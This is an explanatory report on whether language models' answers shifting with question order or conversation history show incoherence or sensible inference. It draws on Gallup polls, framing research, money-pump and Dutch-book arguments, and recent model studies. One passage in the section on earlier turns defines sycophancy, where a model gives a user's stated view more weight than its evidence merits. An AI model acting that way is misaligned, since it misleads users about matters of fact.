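# Context-dependent answers from language models: incoherence or legitimate inference from context

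## Order effects, history effects and the question they raise

Both people and language models can show order effects, which are changes in an answer caused by the order in which questions, options or considerations come. In a standard human example, Gallup asked 1,002 people on 6–7 September 1997 whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether they thought the same of Vice President Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) report in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* that 50% called Clinton honest when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's rating fell from 68% in first place to 60% in second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when comparing their ratings in first place, but 3 points when comparing their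 ratings in second.

Were these people inconsistent, or had they learned something from the first question? Nobody in the poll contradicted themselves, since each person judged each man once. The inconsistency, if there was one, lies in what people would have said: some of those who doubted Gore just after judging Clinton would presumably have vouched for him had Gallup started with him. The paired answers give a clue to what happened. Among people with an opinion on both men, 56% called both honest when Gore came first, against 49% when Clinton did, and 21% called neither honest, against 29%. It looks as if people carried their verdict on the first man over to the second. (The share who judged the two men differently was almost the same in both orders, a regularity called the QQ equality that a later section takes up.)

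The Clinton question contained no fact about Gore, but it may have reminded people that Gore was Clinton's vice president. A person judging Gore alone could overlook that, and it arguably bears on the answer. The survey researcher David Moore, whose 2002 review supplied these figures, attributed the convergence to how similar the two men seemed. Similarity cannot explain all order effects, though, because some widen the gap between ratings. When Gallup ran the same design in 1995 with the Republican leaders Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, Dole's lead grew from 21 points to 31.

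In another of Moore's cases, the earlier question did give people new information. In July 1999 Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Each question opened with a reminder of why the player was ineligible: charges of gambling on games for Rose, and of taking money to fix the 1919 World Series for Jackson. Support for each player was lower when he came second, falling from 66% to 54% for Rose and from 48% to 36% for Jackson, excluding people with no opinion. It isn't obvious why hearing about Jackson should count against Rose, since Rose's offence might be expected to look milder next to a fixed World Series. So even when an earlier question gives people new information, it can still be unclear whether that information justifies the change in their answers.

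### How a conversation reaches a language model

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, examines the Gallup problem in language models. A model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete.

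In a chat, "the text" means the whole conversation so far. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a second turn sends the first one again with it. OpenAI can also store the conversation and do this for the developer, but all the earlier tokens still count as input, and the developer still pays for them. The only limit on the length of the history is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a single request can hold. Claude works the same way, according to Anthropic's *Working with messages*, which adds that the earlier replies in the history need not have come from Claude. A researcher can therefore write the model's side of the conversation, including opinions it never gave, and see what it answers next.

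Every earlier turn in a conversation can affect the next answer. Separate conversations share the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but what a user said in one conversation doesn't reach another unless the new input includes it, as it can in chat products with a memory feature.

An experimenter can put the same questions to a model in both orders, starting a new conversation each time, and observe directly whether the answers change. Gallup could not ask a person about Gore, make that person forget the conversation, and then start again with Clinton, so it could only infer that the same respondent would have answered differently in the other order.

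A history effect is a change in an answer caused by what the user or the model said earlier in the conversation. Asking a model the Clinton and Gore questions in one conversation can produce both an order effect and a history effect, because swapping the questions also changes what precedes each of them. Researchers can separate the two effects by reversing two options within a single question, which changes only the order, or by replacing an opening chat about gardening with one about politics, which changes only the history.

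### Telling a shift from noise

Elicitation is the procedure researchers use to draw out a preference. They might ask for a rating from 1 to 10, but with models they more often use a forced choice, in which the model has to name one of two options and can't answer "it depends". Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that forced choice is attractive because models struggle to apply a rating scale consistently, and a choice between two options doesn't need one.

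A forced choice has to list one option first, and a model may lean towards one position regardless of which option is there. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, presenting the items in every order equally often so that position effects can be measured or averaged out. Suppose a model picks Japan over Peru 90% of the time when Japan is listed first and 50% of the time when it is listed second. The average, 70%, estimates the model's lean towards Japan, and the 40-point difference is the position effect. The difference should be reported along with the average, because a model that always names the first option averages 50%, the same as a model that chooses at random. When Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare countries on questions such as which has better "vibes", about 80% of decisions stayed the same when the order of the two countries was reversed.

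A model's answers also vary when the prompt stays the same, because the software usually draws each token at random according to its probability, so a model might recommend a hatchback in 12 of 20 fresh conversations. An order or history effect is a systematic shift in that rate when the order or history changes. To separate such shifts from random variation, Trhlik and colleagues repeated every query 20 times in each context. With 20 repetitions, the rates for a choice near fifty-fifty have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points between two conditions before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is tolerable for their test, which pools 105 pairs of countries, but much too coarse for a claim about any single pair.

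By the same check, Gallup's evidence for an order effect is stronger for Gore than for Clinton. Among people with an opinion on both men, Gore's rating fell from 76% to 67%, a drop of about three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between samples this large). Clinton's rose from 53% to 59%, about 1.6 times the standard error, and chance would produce a gap that big about one time in nine.

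Some experimenters read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model instead of sampling answers repeatedly. This removes the sampling noise, but Kang points out that it assumes one model's probabilities can stand in for the spread of answers across many people in a poll.

### What a consistent set of preferences would look like

Calling a shift incoherent requires a standard of coherence, and most of the discussion takes one from decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as a buyer's preference for a station wagon over a hatchback. Indifference means valuing two options equally, as a buyer would value two identical wagons at the same price. Transitive preferences carry through a chain, so a buyer who prefers the wagon to the hatchback and the hatchback to a van also prefers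 the wagon to the van.

Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many people's preferences are incomplete. For example, they may have no answer when asked whether they would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. This differs from indifference, which a small improvement to one option would break. Ten dollars off one of two identical wagons would settle the choice between them, but no similarly small benefit settles the choice between the pyramids and the panda.

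Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman illustrate its failure with a study of lung cancer treatments. When the results were given as the number of patients in every hundred who survived, 18% of respondents chose radiation over surgery, compared with 44% when the same results were given as the number who died. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients. Tversky and Kahneman treat invariance as essential to any theory of rational choice, and the principle is hard to dispute as long as the descriptions really are equivalent. Deciding when they are is difficult, and the section after next uses a condition called information equivalence to do so.

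The classic argument against being inconsistent is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves the agent worse off. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a professor who prefers contract C to A, B to C and A to B. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 for each swap and ends up with A again and $60 less. This simple version only works against someone who considers each offer in isolation. A professor who foresaw the whole series could refuse to trade, and Gustafsson also builds versions meant to work against that professor.

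An agent whose ranking flips with the preceding question seems open to similar exploitation, since it might pay to swap A for B in one conversation and pay to swap back in the next. Whether this is irrational depends on whether something relevant changed between the trades. A driver who pays to change cars after reading about a safety defect, and pays to change back when the report turns out to be false, has lost money without acting foolishly.

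### One exchange and three readings

A stable preference is a ranking of options that stays the same when only irrelevant features of the situation change. People who agree that a model's answers shift with context still disagree about what the shift means, and there are three main readings:

- The model has no stable preferences, and what looks like one is a by-product of whatever text happens to come before the question.
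- Earlier turns carry information, and a sensible agent revises its answers in the light of it, which for a model is called in-context updating.
- Preferences are partly made at the moment of asking, in people and perhaps in models, so there was no finished ranking for the answer to report or to betray.

A made-up example fits all of them. A user is choosing between a small hatchback and a station wagon. The user opens one conversation by asking which to buy, and the model recommends the hatchback because it is cheaper and burns less fuel. In another conversation, the user first asks how the two cars did in crash tests, and the model replies that the wagon did better. The user then asks which to buy, in the same words as before, and the model recommends the wagon.

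A defender of in-context updating would say that the model gained information about its user. People who ask about crash tests before buying a car tend to care about safety, so the wagon may well be the best car for them. The model's aim, to recommend the car that suits this buyer, has not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern in people: someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities will drop that preference if they stop believing it does, but will still want good teeth. If the model already had the crash results, however, the exchange gave it no new information about the cars, only the information that the user had asked about them.

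A sceptic about stable preferences would say the model recommends the wagon only because the input now contains a paragraph about crashes that ends in the wagon's favour, and recommending the wagon is a natural way to continue it. If so, the model would have recommended the wagon just as readily if the user had mentioned that the crash-test question was for a child's homework.

On the constructed view, neither recommendation reflects an existing ranking, because the model had not settled how much safety is worth in money and fuel. It settled on a weighting when it had to answer, and safety counted for more because it had just come up. Wang and Busemeyer similarly think people construct their attitudes when needed, especially for new or unusual questions.

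A shift in a model's answers may also be partly legitimate inference and partly incoherence, in which case its size matters as well as its direction. One question about crash tests is only weak evidence of what a buyer wants. A model that went from recommending the hatchback nine times in ten to recommending the wagon nine times in ten could be making a sound inference but giving it far too much weight. The car example is relatively easy because the model is giving advice, and the buyer's wishes plainly matter to the answer. When a researcher asks a model which of two outcomes it would itself prefer, it is much harder to say what relevant information an earlier question could have provided.

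## The case that shifting answers show there are no stable preferences

In Microsoft's *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026), the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz describes someone who asks in an empty chat which framework to use for a web app, gets the answer "React" and says that Claude prefers React. If the same person asks in a workspace full of files written for Svelte, a rival framework, the model will answer "Svelte". Mastykarz says React came up in the empty chat because it dominates the training data, and he argues that the answers reflect the context rather than a preference. It is like asking people for their favourite restaurant in a city they have never visited. They may give a reasonable answer, but you learn nothing about their taste from it.

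The Svelte example is weaker than it looks, because files written for Svelte are a good reason to recommend Svelte, and a human consultant who loved React would probably do the same. Formatting gives a model no such reason to change its answers, yet Mastykarz mentions that it alone can move a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by roughly 5%. Most people would conclude from this that the test is a bit unreliable, not that the model knows nothing.

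### From unstable answers to absent preferences

A more careful version of the argument has three steps:

1. A preference should explain and predict choices across situations. If a colleague prefers tea to coffee, we expect them to pick tea at breakfast and in meetings, whichever drink the waiter happens to name first.
2. Changes that have no bearing on the options alter a model's answers.
3. So the answers report the situation in which someone asked, and there is no standing preference behind them.

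Many philosophers would accept something like the first step. Interpretationists, for example, hold that a system has beliefs and desires when these best explain its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat the crucial question as whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals, and they leave it open.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence for the second step. The researchers gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongs and asked which wrong was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being, so there were 21 possible pairs of principles. They tested the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 choices across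 the five models. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the more likely answers fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. In only 8 of those did the model follow its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Swapping the two sentences changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, the swap moved physical harm from the worst wrong in Grok's ranking to the second least bad. Wasson and colleagues hold that where no ranking fits the choices, "no attribution of moral weighing is warranted".

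The choices were not random, however. If a coin toss had settled each pair, only about one set of choices in 400 would have formed a consistent ranking. Some of this order may come from the position of the sentences. A model that favours whichever sentence comes first can produce a consistent ranking that reverses when the sentences are swapped, and Grok's ranking reversed almost exactly. The figure of 26 in 30 also counts a swap between two neighbouring principles the same as a near-complete reversal.

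When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models had a clean ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. Physical harm came out worst and disloyalty least bad, as they do for most people. The researchers call this an artefact because the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones. But averaging over both orders is meant to remove position effects, and it would be odd for four separately trained models to agree so closely if their answers reflected only position. The models may have agreed about severity, since human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts at every level.

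### Why invariance seemed beyond dispute

The sceptic's claim that such shifts are a fault depends on description invariance, the principle that preferences should not change when the same options are described differently. Tversky and his co-authors called this principle "normatively unassailable", as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) recall in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, they tend to gamble.

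The argument for invariance is that what matters is what happens to the 600 people, and the wording doesn't change that. If one programme is better, it is better under both descriptions, so anyone who would switch with the wording would choose the worse programme in one of the two cases. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths is an exception, because that number is the same for both programmes and they can choose either. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no theory could accurately describe both how people choose and how they should choose, because people make reversals that rational choice rules out.

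If they are right, and swapping two sentences is only a redescription, a model that changes its verdict after the swap has made at least one mistake. That would make the model irrational, but it wouldn't show that the model has no preferences. Tversky and Kahneman never concluded that people have none. Their prospect theory describes how people value outcomes, including how those values change when a loss is described as a gain.

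McKenzie and colleagues dispute the invariance principle, arguing that it assumes that preferences are complete and that descriptions convey no relevant information. They also question a common defence of the principle, that people want their choices to obey it. In recent studies, participants often saw nothing unreasonable in answering differently when the wording changed, and hearing the arguments on both sides did little to change their minds.

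### Goldstein's exploitability argument

Experiments can only show that particular models are inconsistent. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any next-word predictor has to be. His argument assumes that an ideally rational model's probabilities would follow the meaning of sentences, so that its chance of answering yes to "is A true?" equals its chance of answering no to "is A not true?". He calls this semantic coherence. Now suppose a model's answers about three actions reflect the following uncertainty over how to rank them:

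| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model gives A a probability of 60%, because A is above B in the first and third rows. For the same reason, it gives B 60% against C, and C 60% against A. If it always outputs the most likely answer, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and will pay a small amount for each swap until it is back to the option it started with. As Gustafsson notes, an agent can escape a simple money pump by looking ahead, but a model that gets each offer in a new conversation has no information that the offers form a series.

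Every ranking in the table is transitive. The cycle appears because the model in effect takes a separate majority vote among the rankings for each pair, and such votes can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. An agent choosing by value might instead give each action two points for first place and one for second, then average the points over the four rankings. All three actions would score one point, so the agent would have no reason to pay for any swap. Therefore, as Goldstein writes, "probability cannot be forced into the shape of expected value", and choosing the most likely description of an action is a different task from choosing the most valuable action.

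He makes a parallel argument about forecasts. A model's most likely answers could be 30% for one event, 40% for a second that can't happen if the first does, and 30% for the chance that either happens. At those prices, someone who bought a bet paying $100 on each event and sold one paying $100 if either happened would lose $40 whatever the outcome, which is called a Dutch book.

Goldstein's examples work, but they don't show that every predictor must be inconsistent. A semantically coherent model can spread its probability over many rankings and still answer consistently, although he writes that these two conditions are enough to make it inconsistent. Suppose a model chooses A over B with 73% probability, B over C with 73%, and A over C with 88%. These figures fit a spread over all six possible rankings, yet the model's most likely answers always follow the order A, B, C.

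Language models naturally produce probabilities of this kind, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. A model gives each token a score *u*, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*u*/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. This is mathematically the same as adding a random error to each score and taking the highest total, which is how economists' random utility model describes human choice. If more valuable options get higher scores, the most likely answer is also the most valuable one. Goldstein mentions a similar possibility in a footnote and leaves it for further work.

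The scores may not follow the same values from one prompt to the next, so Buchanan and Foster tested whether they do. They asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and risk, without writing out any reasoning. The choices were transitive or very nearly so. Reordering the options, or adding a third option worse than both, changed how strongly the models favoured one over the other. But their order of preference usually stayed the same, and it changed only when two options were almost level.

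Goldstein adds that a model that samples its answers can be money-pumped if it gives any probability to two rankings. That is true, but anyone who occasionally picks the wrong option can also end up in a cycle, so being open to a money pump is weak evidence against having a ranking. Goldstein also assumes that a model's choices reflect a probability distribution over rankings. Only 13 of the 60 sets collected by Wasson and colleagues fitted any such distribution. Goldstein would count that failure as irrational too, but it suggests that much of the inconsistency in real models has a different source from the one he describes.

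### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Goldstein's argument starts from models trained to predict text, but current chatbots also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. He considers this irrelevant because a chatbot still chooses its words according to their probabilities. But his argument also requires the model to remain uncertain, and he defends that premise on the grounds that intermediate probabilities are the best way to predict varied human text. That defense doesn't carry over to training that rewards good choices, so reinforcement learning removes much of the support for his premise, though it doesn't show that the premise is false.

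There is some evidence that reinforcement learning helps. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a game in which Google's Gemma 2 27B had to find the best of several options with uncertain payoffs. The model's written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was correct, the model took the best action in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it took the best action it had already tried. We would expect such a gap from Goldstein's distinction between describing a good action and choosing one. Reinforcement learning on two smaller Gemma models reduced their regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best action. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews a study in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes made a model's forecasts harder to exploit, although the training did not reward consistency.

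Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models obeyed transitivity and three other axioms of rational choice more often when they reasoned before answering. Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to read the probabilities, so the moral rankings may be less consistent than they would have been with reasoning on.

But training after the prediction stage doesn't always improve consistency. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that only the versions tuned for chat violated transitivity. This result is also awkward for Goldstein, because his argument should apply most directly to the versions trained only to predict text.

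Recent models still give probabilities that a bettor could exploit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 related stock market events, with a new session for each question. One model gave 40% and 38.33% to two non-overlapping ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, when the sum is 78.33%. The average profit a bettor could guarantee ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Random variation was not the main cause for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time. Its forecasts became less coherent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%.

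When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. Goldstein notes that a model with its earlier answers in context can fit the next one to them, so he distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be consistent across conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one conversation. Andrews and Sarkar tested forecasts, not preferences, but their result suggests that a model could lack stable preferences across conversations and still have fairly stable ones within each. Trhlik and colleagues similarly say that a model's preferences are well defined only in the context in which researchers assessed them.

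### No preferences, inconsistent preferences or a poor test

Suppose a model rates disloyalty as worse than sacrilege, then gives the opposite answer when the two options swap places. It might have no preference between them, inconsistent preferences, or a preference that the question failed to measure. Each conclusion needs a further premise, though people often confuse these conclusions with one another.

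To conclude that the model has no preference, we need to know how much stability a preference requires. On the strictest view, only an agent that satisfies all the axioms of decision theory has beliefs and desires. Goldstein thinks this is too strong, since human preferences may also be intransitive. He suggests that people mostly pursue what they value, and that noise or particular biases explain their lapses. By contrast, he suggests, token probabilities explain everything a model outputs. But even if token probabilities fully explain the outputs, preferences may explain them too, just as a full account of someone's neurons wouldn't show that they had no reason for ordering tea. If the probabilities follow a stable scale of value, both explanations are true.

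Two conflicting answers show that a model has inconsistent preferences only if both express a preference and nothing relevant changed between them. A model that always picks the first sentence doesn't meet the first condition, because its answers don't reflect a view about disloyalty. The model's assigned role also matters. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role, since it isn't clear that a model acting as a weather forecaster should agree with the same model acting as someone else.

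We can blame the test only if we have independent evidence of the preference. Otherwise we could explain away every failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with such evidence. Models have trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters, so the failure is weak evidence about their ability to count. For moral choices, the averaged ranking from one batch of questions might predict the answers to a new batch. If it did, we would have good reason to think position effects had hidden a real preference.

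Grzankowski and colleagues use the name "robustness strategy" for inferring from a model's unstable answers that it lacks some mental capacity. They compare it to the case of a student who does well on their tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, which gives the tutor reason to doubt that the student understands arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that instability can justify lower confidence that a model has the capacity, but they deny that it proves the capacity is absent, because the failure may have an equally good explanation that is compatible with the model having it. Goldstein is more sceptical, but even he says only that models may be too incoherent to have beliefs and desires. The outright claim that models have no preferences comes from the Microsoft post, whose main example is the easiest to explain as good advice.

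### People's answers shift too

One reply to the sceptic is that people's answers also change with the order of questions, and this doesn't show that people lack preferences. The people Gallup polled in 1997 had opinions of Al Gore even though question order affected their answers. Grzankowski and colleagues make the same point about reasoning. People sometimes judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, but psychologists don't conclude that people can't judge probabilities.

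The sceptic can answer that people keep some commitments fixed. A buyer may waver between a hatchback and a station wagon, but won't choose a car that is more expensive and worse in every other respect just because the dealer mentioned it first. Wasson and colleagues note that human choices, including moral ones, have passed tests of transitivity even though order and wording affect them. The comparison with models isn't quite fair, because researchers must estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated trials, and pooling answers can create a ranking that no single set of answers shows. Wasson and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether order effects are larger in models than in people.

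Models do appear to keep some preferences fixed. The models Buchanan and Foster tested rejected investments with lower returns and higher risk. In the moral choices, physical harm was among the two worst wrongs in 28 of the 36 sets that fitted a ranking, and it was never ranked least bad when the sentences were in their original order. When the sentences were swapped, it was ranked least bad four times. This shift is better evidence for the sceptic than a changed answer about web frameworks, because someone who firmly believed that physical harm is among the worst wrongs would not rank it least bad when two sentences were swapped.

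## The case that earlier turns carry information a sensible agent should use

In *Framing effects and rationality*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie argue that researchers studying people have often been too quick to assume that a change of wording conveys no relevant information. Their main example is attribute framing, in which an experimenter describes the same feature of something either positively or negatively. People prefer ground beef described as 75% lean to beef described as 25% fat, and they are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate is 80% than when told its mortality rate is 20%.

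The two descriptions of the treatment are logically equivalent, so anything a patient can infer from the survival rate also follows from the mortality rate. It seems, then, that the two descriptions can't justify different decisions. Sher and McKenzie accept this reasoning but deny that it applies to the experiments, because the patient also learns which description the doctor used. A doctor who could have said either "80% survival" or "20% mortality" may have had a reason for choosing one over the other.

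Sher and McKenzie therefore replace logical equivalence with a stricter condition, information equivalence. Two presentations are information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Information leakage occurs when a speaker's choice of wording or order conveys something relevant beyond what the words literally say. The revised principle of description invariance is that information-equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice.

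### How much a choice of words can tell a listener

The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a doctor can use wording A, the survival rate, or wording B, the mortality rate. Let C be the condition that the treatment works better than the usual one. The doctor uses A with probability 0.7 when C holds and 0.4 when it doesn't, and the patient starts by giving C a probability of 0.5. Then:

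P(C | A) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64

P(C | B) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33

The patient hears the same statistic either way, but should be almost twice as confident in the treatment after wording A (64%) as after the other wording (33%). Accepting the treatment in the first case and declining it in the second is not inconsistent.

Hearing A multiplies the odds on C by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and hearing B multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Whenever a speaker is more likely to say A if C is true than if it is false, the multiplier for A is above 1 and the multiplier for B is below 1. So unless the listener was already certain whether C is true, hearing A must leave C more probable than hearing B does. If the doctor picks the wording by tossing a coin, both multipliers are 1 and the probability of C stays at 0.5.

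The patient would also be wrong to become more confident in the treatment no matter which wording the doctor uses. In this example, the doctor uses A 55% of the time, and the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how often each wording comes up, is the original 50%.

In framing experiments, researchers assign the wordings at random, which McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge makes the wording uninformative. But participants usually don't know this, and respond as they would to a doctor or a butcher. McKenzie and colleagues compare this to a visual illusion in which two identical tabletops on a page seem to have different shapes because viewers read certain lines as signs of depth, which works well with real tables. People or models who were told that the wording is random would no longer have this justification for responding to it, and a later section uses this as a test.

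### What the order of a conversation can reveal

The derivation also holds if A and B are two orders for raising the same topics, or two ways to open a conversation, rather than two wordings. In the car example, suppose that 70% of buyers who put safety first open by asking about crash tests, compared with 40% of other buyers, and that everyone else opens by asking about fuel. A model that initially thinks it 50% likely that a user puts safety first should raise that to 64% if the user opens with crash tests.

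Suppose the wagon is worth $3,000 more than the hatchback to a buyer who puts safety first, and $4,000 less to any other buyer. Before the user has asked anything, the wagon is worth $500 less on average, so the hatchback is the better recommendation. The wagon is worth about $450 more after the crash-test question, and about $1,700 less after a fuel question. A modest change in what the model believes about the buyer can therefore reverse its recommendation without changing how it values safety and money.

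Researchers can learn little from a reversed recommendation about whether the model overreacted, because the same update would have left the recommendation unchanged if prices had been slightly different. To judge the size of the update, they would need the model's estimate of what the buyer cares about, not just the car it recommends. If the user adds that the crash-test question was for a child's homework, the update should mostly disappear, because parents help with homework whether or not they worry about car safety.

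Earlier turns can reveal more than a user's goals. A user who asks how a drug affects a particular liver enzyme and then asks about side effects probably wants a more technical answer than one who began by asking what the drug was for. If someone asks whether a $40,000 wagon is expensive, the sensible answer may be "no" after a discussion of luxury cars and "yes" after one of used hatchbacks, because the discussion set the standard of comparison. If the user has been writing a scene about a dishonest car dealer, a question about which car to push may be about the scene.

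Information that a user's wording leaks must also be relevant to the question. A buyer's concern for safety is relevant to which car the buyer should get, but not to which car did better in the crash tests. When the wording leaks an opinion about a matter of fact, the model should give that opinion only as much weight as the user's knowledge justifies. Giving a user's stated view more weight than it merits as evidence is called sycophancy.

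Language models could plausibly learn to infer what a person wants from earlier turns. Training on human text rewards accurate prediction, and what people bring up first helps to predict what they will want later. Inference is therefore a possible explanation for a shift in a model's answers, but this doesn't show that any particular shift came from inference.

### Whether speakers leak and listeners notice

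The derivation assumes that speakers' choices of words depend on the facts. Sher and McKenzie tested this by having people roll a die six times and describe the result. Some participants had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that both kinds could easily produce three blacks and three whites. Among participants who rolled three of each, 83% mentioned how often black came up if black was the rarer colour on their die, but only 36% did if it was the more common one. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

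A listener who knew these rates could learn a good deal about the die. If they started out 50% confident that black was the rarer colour, hearing "the die came up black three out of six times" should raise their confidence to about 70%. Hearing the same result described in terms of white should lower it to 21%.

To study listeners, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Participants chose the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than for a half-full one. The result was the same with quarters and three-quarters. Participants didn't realise what the experiment was about, so people seem to pick up on such wording without trying to.

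Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion. An earlier study found that people playing a supervisor gave a research team more money when they read about its 30 successes in 50 projects than when they read about its 20 failures. Sher and McKenzie tested which figure people would choose to report. They described a team as either brilliant and widely admired or hopeless, with the same success rate in both cases. Participants were much more likely to report the team's successes when it was described as brilliant. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think that the speaker admires the team.

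These experiments show that the information exists and that listeners respond to it, but they don't show that it explains the framing effect. Leong and colleagues examined that link in 2017. In one of their scenarios, doctors have treated a rare disease the same way for 20 years, and a new treatment has become available. Participants read either that 85% of patients survive at least five years after the new treatment, or that 15% die within five years. The scenario doesn't give the old treatment's results, so readers have to guess whether 85% is good.

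They tested the role of such guesses using descriptions of a basketball player. One group read about the player's record in terms of shots made or shots missed, then estimated the average record of other players. Those who read about shots made guessed a lower average. The researchers gave these estimates as background facts to a second group, who rated a player described in neutral terms. The second group rated the player higher when their background facts came from someone who had read about shots made. The first group's guesses were therefore enough to reproduce the framing effect in people who had never seen the positive or negative wording and could not have been swayed by its associations.

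Two members of the same team had already used this method on a case closer to a conversation, where seeing one option changes the rating of another. One job candidate had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar programming language, and the other had written 70 but had lower grades. People who saw both offered the second candidate a higher salary, but among people who saw only one, the first got higher offers. This reversal need not be inconsistent, because someone who sees only one candidate has little idea whether 70 programs is a lot. The groups gave very different estimates of what was typical, and when new participants received those estimates and rated a single candidate, the same reversal appeared.

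If people rely on how a question is presented because they lack information, presentation should affect them less when they have that information. Sher and McKenzie describe evidence of this from research on how people test hypotheses. Participants considered a claim such as "if a person has personality type Y, then he or she has genotype B". They thought a person with both Y and B supported it better than a person with neither. Other participants saw a logically equivalent claim about the alternative personality type and genotype, and they thought the person with neither Y nor B supported it better. That makes sense if people usually phrase hypotheses in terms of rare things, because a match between two rare things is stronger evidence. When the hypotheses concerned familiar conditions such as HIV infection and the researchers reminded participants which events were rare, the framing effect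 almost disappeared. Similarly, a model that already knows a lot about two cars should learn little about the cars themselves from how a user describes them.

*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports more mixed results from attempts to make wording less informative. It describes six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people in total. In some, the speaker appeared to have less freedom to choose the wording, and in others the speaker and the listener were competitors. Competition consistently weakened the framing effect, as it should if people treat wording as a kind of advice. Limiting the speaker's freedom weakened it only some of the time. The leakage account doesn't easily explain this, because speakers who can't choose their words reveal nothing by using them. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that competition makes people think about a speaker's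 motives more readily than a lack of choice does. Positive wording may also have some appeal of its own, which people don't correct for. Experiments on models, described later in this report, vary the reliability of a source in a similar way.

The order of two names in a sentence can convey information too. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had 597 American adults read a short report about children's maths scores. Some versions said that girls do just as well as boys, and others that boys do just as well as girls. Both sentences express equality, but each implies that the group named second sets the standard. Participants then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Most said that the sentences about equality had influenced them, and 51% of these people chose boys when boys came second, compared with 29% when girls did. Among the rest, 77%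 chose boys when boys came second, compared with 35% when girls did.

Participants who did better on a separate test of working out what such sentences imply about made-up groups were also more likely to choose the group named second. This supports the idea that the effect depends on understanding the speaker and not on carelessness. The effect was weaker among participants who mentioned the sentences, and Holmes and colleagues think this is because they may have recognised the implication as a stereotype and rejected it. When the report compared children from Montana and Wyoming, whom people don't stereotype in this way, the effect was similar whether or not participants mentioned the sentences.

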